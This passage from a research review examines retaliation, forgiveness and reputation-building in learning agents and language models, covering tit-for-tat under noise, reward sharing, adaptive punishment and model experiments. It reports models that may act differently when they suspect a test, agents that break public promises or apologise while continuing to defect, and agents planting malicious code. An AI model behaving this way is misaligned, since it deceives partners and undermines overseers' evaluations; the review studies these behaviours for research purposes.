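Some learning agents store estimates of future reward, which researchers can read directly. Suppose the seller estimates that its position is worth 60 after a refusal and 45 after a sale, and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9. Refusing an offer of 70 is then worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, while accepting is worth an immediate gain of 10 plus 0.9 × 45, or 50.5. The seller refuses because of the gap between 60 and 45. If the gap disappears when the log is hidden, the agent has probably learned that its record affects later offers. If there was never a gap, expected gains can't explain why it refuses. But the estimates can be wrong, as they were in Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner.

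Language models need other methods. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from a model's internal activity. Fan and colleagues trained a probe on one-shot economic decisions, and it was right 82% of the time on new ones. For the ultimatum game, they labelled accepted offers as high in altruism and refused offers as low. The probe therefore learned to recognise the choice, and it would give the same reading for a spiteful refusal as for one meant to impress later buyers.

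A probe for reputation-building would have to detect a belief, such as "later buyers will see this". Researchers could train it on prompts that state who will see the log, without asking for a decision, and then apply it while the model decides whether to accept an offer. Even an accurate probe would show only that the information is present in the model's activity, not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers could strengthen or weaken that activity and see whether refusals change. In a similar test for risk, Fan and colleagues strengthened two risk-related features of a model's activity, and the prize at which the model began to prefer a gamble fell from about 125 tokens to about 75 or less.

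The model's written reasoning is easier to get but may not describe the cause of its choice. People's explanations of revenge can be unreliable in the same way. A review quoted by Macé and colleagues reports that people cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge, yet they set the punishment to fit the offence more than to deter, and also take revenge on people they will never meet again. A model that learned from human explanations could likewise cite deterrence when it takes revenge, even if deterrence was not the cause.

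In Affonso's study, the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation up to round nine, then switched to words such as "defect" in round ten. This fits a reputational motive, but any model that explains its moves would change its vocabulary when it changes its move. Asking a model for an explanation can also change its behaviour. When Liu and colleagues had models report their emotions during the game, the models punished more.

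Written reasoning is more useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Jung and colleagues noticed that one model kept calculating the expected payoff of a single round and concluding that it should defect. They added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with generous and with extortionate opponents then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, which supports the idea that considering only one round had been part of the cause. Researchers can also test a hypothesis by editing the reasoning and letting the model continue from there, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents' plans.

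### Agents that suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises an experiment, and many prompts make an experiment easy to recognise. Shi and colleagues, for example, tell each agent that it is in "a strategic game" and has to maximise its outcome. Fan and colleagues made no such announcement, but one of the features they found active in ultimatum responders was labelled "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". This is only a hint that the model registered the experiment, because another model wrote the labels and the feature wasn't among the most active. It also doesn't show that the model's choice depended on registering the experiment.

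A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes a reputation test especially hard to interpret, because the experimenter is also an audience. A model that expects its developer to read the transcript might accept a low offer to seem agreeable, or give the textbook answer to seem competent. A model that doesn't believe the log is hidden will refuse as often in private as in public, so it will seem to refuse out of habit even if it is building a reputation. Researchers can ask separate copies of the model who they think will see the refusal, so that the question doesn't affect the decision. They can also place the same offers within a long run of ordinary sales work and check whether the difference between public and private refusal rates stays the same.

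## Noise, forgiveness and training choices that limit retaliation

Two agents can retaliate against each other for a long time out of habit alone, without any of the other motives tested in the previous section. If each copies the other's last move, a single mistake can start a feud. Designers can shorten these feuds, but an agent that forgives too readily gives others a reason to exploit it.

### One mistake between two copiers

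Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They cooperate until A defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies the defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. Then A copies B's defection, while B goes back to cooperating. They keep taking turns to defect, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Only another mistake can end this pattern. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both cooperate again. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until a further mistake sets them alternating again.

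When mistakes are equally likely in either direction, the pair ends up alternating half the time, with both players cooperating a quarter of the time and both defecting a quarter of the time. Each of the four outcomes therefore occurs in a quarter of rounds, and each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

Making mistakes rarer delays the first feud but doesn't raise this long-run average. If each player makes a mistake on 1% of its moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. If each makes a mistake on one move in a million, the first comes after about 500,000 rounds, so most pairs would finish a short game without a feud.

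### Generosity and contrition

One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after its partner cooperates and forgives a defection with probability g. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a version that forgives one defection in three. We can derive that figure by working out how often a player can forgive before its partner gains by defecting.

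A partner that defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 in the first round, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round, it loses 3 if the other player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. Defecting brings no overall gain if

2 ≤ 3(1 − g), or g ≤ 1/3

A partner that always defects averages 5g + (1 − g) = 1 + 4g. This is below 3 when g is below one half, so the limit of one third is stricter.

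When g is one third, feuds die out. B retaliates against A's mistake with probability 2/3, A retaliates against that defection with probability 2/3, and so on. A mistake therefore causes 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2 further defections on average. Including the mistake, that makes three defections, each of which lowers the pair's total for the round from 6 to 5, so the pair loses about 3 points. If both players make mistakes on 1% of their moves, each averages about 2.97 points per round. At 10%, each still averages about 2.74.

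The limit is lower when the game may end soon, because it may end before the other player can retaliate. If each round is followed by another with probability w, g can be at most 1 − 2/(3w). That is about 26% when w is 0.9, and zero when w is two thirds.

Contrite tit-for-tat ends a feud faster by tracking who is at fault. A player is in good standing if it cooperated in the last round, or if it defected while it was in good standing and the other player wasn't. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. A player using this strategy defects only when it is in good standing and the other player isn't.

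Suppose A and B both play contrite tit-for-tat, and A defects by mistake. A is in bad standing, so it cooperates in the next round while B retaliates. B's retaliation was justified and A has cooperated, so both are in good standing and return to cooperating. The mistake causes only one further defection. A partner that defects on purpose gains 2, then loses 3 if it cooperates during the retaliation, so contrite tit-for-tat is also harder to exploit than the generous version.

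However, contrition works only if both players agree on who was at fault. Suppose A wrongly believes that B defected. A retaliates and considers this justified, but B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. A then considers B's retaliation unprovoked, and they keep taking turns defecting, just as two tit-for-tat players would. A software agent can often check its own log to see whether it sent the wrong order, but it may have no way to tell whether a missing payment from its partner was a refusal or a network failure.

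The better strategy also depends on what the other players do. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that generosity works well against players that haven't adapted to errors, and contrition works even better against players that have. In experiments with people by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, errors also reduced cooperation when a partner played strict tit-for-tat, and generosity helped overcome this.

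### How language models respond to a defection

An early and often repeated result is that language models don't resume cooperating after an opponent defects. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that.

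This is weak evidence of a grudge, because defecting also earned the highest score. GPT-4 scored 90 with that study's payoffs, and would have scored 72 if it had forgiven the program. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. When they instead told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again after the defection. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from these results.

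Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured responses more directly. They described each possible outcome of the previous round to a model and asked for its next move, 50 times per outcome. The prompt called the options L and R and didn't mention mistakes. From these replies, we can work out what would happen if two copies of a model were cooperating and one defected by accident:

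| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | What follows one mistake between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | They take turns to defect until another mistake |
| GPT-4o | 0% | Both defect from then on |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | Cooperation returns after about nine or ten rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | Cooperation returns after about four rounds |
| GPT-5 | 0% | Cooperation returns after about three rounds |

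When playing a copy of itself, GPT-5 would return to cooperation fastest after a mistake, even though it never cooperates right after its partner has exploited it. The two copies soon defect in the same round, and GPT-5 responds to mutual defection by cooperating again. GPT-4o doesn't, so two copies of it would never stop retaliating.

Claude's strategy is called Forgiver because it cooperates after every outcome except being exploited. Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments in which the five models' strategies played each other and themselves, and Forgiver came first in 12. But it handles errors badly when it plays itself. If the players made rare mistakes, two Forgivers would spend half their time taking turns to defect, and their average payoff would be 2.75.

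Forgiveness also varies with the experiment. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave models the full history of each match. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, their Claude model returned to cooperation about 63% of the time after being exploited, compared with 16–47% for OpenAI's models and about 3% for Gemini. In the largest comparison, Cuhel and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that the models differed markedly in how they forgave and exploited others. After observing a model in five to ten scenarios, the researchers could predict about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones. A developer can therefore learn something useful from a short test of its own model, but results for another model may not carry over.

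The wording of the prompt also affects how forgiving models are. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always. Adding "Think about fair outcomes" moved all five models towards Forgiver. Many experiments prompt language models to maximize their score, which may make the models look less forgiving than they would be under a neutral prompt.

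### Noise and the survival of aggressive strategies

Errors can also determine which strategies survive when agents compete. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used three styles of prompt to ask four models for repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. The models were GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of twelve agents. More successful agents were more likely to be copied, and the copies replaced other agents until only one attitude remained.

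In populations that started with four agents of each attitude, aggressive agents took over in 13% of runs on average when moves went through as intended, and in 29% when each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The share rose for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. With a prompt that asked for a strategy directly, it rose from 2% to 24% for Claude and from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

This is good evidence that errors weaken the advantage of cooperative strategies. It doesn't show that feuds are the cause, though Zúñiga Bolívar points out that strategies like tit-for-tat depend on clear signals of cooperation. The error rate was also high, since a 10% chance of a flip for each player means that at least one move is flipped in 19% of rounds. The average of 29% is slightly below the one third we would expect if attitude made no difference, so errors removed most of the cooperative strategies'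 advantage without giving aggressive ones an advantage.

Errors may reduce cooperation less in newer models, but the evidence is weak. They lowered the share of cooperative outcomes by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier study. Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that chance could easily explain the difference.

### Errors and varied partners in training

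Agents that never experience a mistake in training don't learn to recover from one, so the kind of excessive punishment that Macé and colleagues describe can go uncorrected. Adding occasional errors would expose this weakness, and a more forgiving agent would then earn more.

The evidence that this works comes mainly from evolutionary simulations. Patrick Grim describes a 1992 result by Nowak and Sigmund in which generous tit-for-tat, rather than tit-for-tat, eventually prevailed in a world with random errors. This seems to conflict with Zúñiga Bolívar's finding that errors help aggressive strategies, but the populations in that study could only choose among strategies that the models had already written. Learning agents could develop a more suitable one. The amount of error probably matters too, because if partners defect by accident very often, an agent has difficulty learning that its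 own behaviour affects theirs.

Training with varied partners is another option. Mixed groups helped learning-aware agents reach cooperation in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, but recovering from a mistake is a different skill. Researchers could measure recovery by forcing one trained agent to defect once, as they have done with price cuts, and counting the rounds until cooperation returns.

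### Rewards that include others' payoffs

A developer can also make retaliation less attractive by giving each agent a share of its partner's payoff. Suppose an agent's training reward is its own payoff plus half of its partner's. These are its rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1.5 |

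The agent now gets more by cooperating with a defector than by defecting in return, so it has no immediate reason to retaliate against an accidental defection. But it still gets more by defecting against a cooperator. These rewards have the structure of Chicken, a game in which a reputation for aggression is useful. With these payoffs, this happens when the agent's reward includes between one quarter and two thirds of its partner's payoff. Above two thirds, cooperating is always the better choice. A developer who adds too small a share could therefore replace accidental feuds with contests over which agent will back down.

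An agent that cares this much about its partner is easy to exploit, as were the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the pair's total reward. Rewarding equality instead of total payoff can make agents punish too much, as Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents did when they wasted a large amount of reward on fines.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods, including D3C, in which agents learn to mix their rewards with those of others. Two agents trained with D3C learned to leave each other's coins alone, though more slowly than with the researchers' own method. In a foraging game with twelve agents, D3C did worse than ordinary selfish learning.

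### Punishment that adjusts to the offence

Tang and colleagues' own method, called APC, keeps punishment but limits how much of it agents use. It works in three steps:

1. A network learns which of another agent's moves would most reduce the punisher's reward. It treats a move as a defection if it gives that move a higher probability than an even split among all possible moves would.
2. The more harmful the move, the larger the fine. The punisher also loses reward in proportion to the fine.
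3. The chance of punishing falls when punishment doesn't work. It equals 1 minus the share of earlier periods in which the other agent's defections failed to decline. If punishment failed in seven of ten such periods, the chance is 30%.

In a public-goods game with partial contributions, contributing nothing incurred the full fine, two small contribution levels incurred 79% and 70% of it, and a full contribution incurred none. Agents trained with APC learned to cooperate in all four of the more complex games that Tang and colleagues tried. When they replaced the trained network with a random one, cooperation mostly collapsed, so cooperation depended on punishing the right moves.

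The falling chance of punishment made little difference when APC agents trained together. In the coin game, they earned 24.63 with it and 24.62 without it, because they soon stopped defecting, which left little to punish. It did make a difference against programs that always defected. APC agents often fined these programs at first and then largely stopped, while agents without this feature kept losing reward on fines that had no effect.

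This is decent evidence that proportionate fines can support cooperation, but it doesn't show that agents will choose to punish proportionately. APC's formula determines when they punish, which avoids the second-order free-rider problem without solving it. The network also evaluates only moves in the game, so one fine doesn't provoke another. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a punishment looks just like an attack, a smaller punishment would make a feud milder but might not end it.

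Giving up on stubborn offenders also has a drawback, because an opponent that understood the rule could ignore the fines until they stopped. If a chain store fought only while fighting reduced entry, entrants would have a reason to keep entering.

### Memory and a forgiving tone

Designers also choose how much of the past an agent sees. *The Memory Curse* (2026) finds that language-model agents tend to cooperate less when they see a longer history, and links this to systematic retaliation by models that reason before choosing. When models chose without reasoning first, some behaved erratically from run to run, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma whether it saw no earlier rounds or 80. A shorter history hides a partner's old defections, but also evidence that the partner is usually reliable.

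A model that sounds forgiving may not act that way. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with forgiveness and had another model rate the responses. The ratings rose in every game, but strengthening the pattern a lot tended to make them a worse guide to how forgiving the model's choices were. Developers who train on how responses read should therefore check the moves separately.

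### Apologies, contracts and arbitration

An agent that knows it made a mistake could tell its partner, but no model in Payne's nuclear crises did this after an accidental escalation. An apology alone is weak evidence of an accident, because an agent that defected on purpose can send the same message. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested apologies and compensation with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3, and found that an agent may apologise and then keep defecting.

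Promises have the same problem. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), four frontier models broke their public announcements in 54–68% of scenarios on average. The prompt told them to maximize their outcome, so agents without that instruction may do so less often.

Compensation makes an apology more credible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mistaken defection gains the defector 2 points and reduces its partner's payoff by 3. If the defector gives its partner 3 points, the partner has no loss to avenge, and an agent that defected on purpose would end up 1 point worse off than if it had cooperated. The same transfer works whether or not the defection was an accident, so nobody has to judge the defector's motive.

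A contract can fix such payments in advance. *CoopEval* compared contracts with repeated play, reputation and mediation, which lets players have a third party choose their moves. Contracts and mediation were the most effective among capable models. Both need a reliable record of what each agent did, because a contract that charged the wrong agent could start a new dispute.

When the record is in doubt, agents can ask a human to decide. Agents did this in many of the truces Anthropic reported, but they had also apologised and removed their malicious code, so we can't tell how much the prospect of arbitration contributed. A human may take hours to respond, and software agents can exchange thousands of hostile moves in that time. Arbitration would work better if agents had to stop retaliating while they waited.

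### How much forgiveness is safe

An agent that is known to forgive encourages its partners to test it by defecting. Suppose an agent forgives half of all defections, and its partner defects every second round. The partner averages 3.25 points per round, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, while the forgiving agent averages only 2. If the agent instead forgives one defection in three, the same partner averages 3 and gains nothing by defecting.

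But the forgiver still averages only 2.17 in that case. The limit of one third removes the incentive to exploit the forgiver, but it doesn't protect the forgiver from a partner that is spiteful or wants to outscore it. Forgiving slightly less often, say 30% of the time, would at least make each test a small loss for the partner.

Language models can forgive too much or too little. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models did very badly in hostile tournaments because they were so cooperative, while Gemini's readiness to punish was an advantage. In *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, an informal experiment by the blogger cortwave, agents that knew betrayals could be accidental forgave them at first but retaliated after several in a row. They soon stopped cooperating with a cheater that betrayed them in every round, but a cheater did better by betraying them only occasionally, when the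 betrayal could pass for an accident.

An agent can limit this kind of cheating by counting its partner's defections. Suppose honest partners defect by mistake on 1% of their moves, and the agent forgives the first three defections in 100 rounds. An honest partner will exceed that limit in only about 2% of games. A cheater that uses all three gets about two more unpunished defections than an honest partner would, worth 4 points in a game where steady cooperation earns 300. But the agent needs a good estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 5%, most honest partners will exceed the limit and be treated as cheaters.

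### Feuds and deliberate toughness

Measures that stop feuds from starting by accident don't necessarily stop an agent from escalating to build a reputation. Contrition helps only when an agent accepts that it was at fault, and a seller that refuses an offer of 70 to impress later buyers hasn't made a mistake. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections whatever their cause, but it doesn't change what an agent could gain by looking tough. In a market where refusals raise later offers, training with errors could teach an agent to forgive accidents and still refuse every deliberate low offer.

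Other measures affect both kinds of retaliation. A shorter memory makes a reputation less valuable and feuds shorter. APC reduces punishment that doesn't change the target's behaviour, even if the punishment would have impressed onlookers. Contracts can remove the need for threats if the agents can agree on terms, but bargaining over those terms gives them a new reason to hold out.

Researchers could separate the two kinds of retaliation by forcing an agent's partner to defect once and varying whether the agent knows the defection was an accident and whether future partners will see its response. An agent that merely copies its partner's moves would retaliate in all four conditions. One that retaliates only against deliberate offences would not do so when it knew the defection was an accident. An agent that punished a known accident only when future partners were watching would probably be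 doing so for its reputation.
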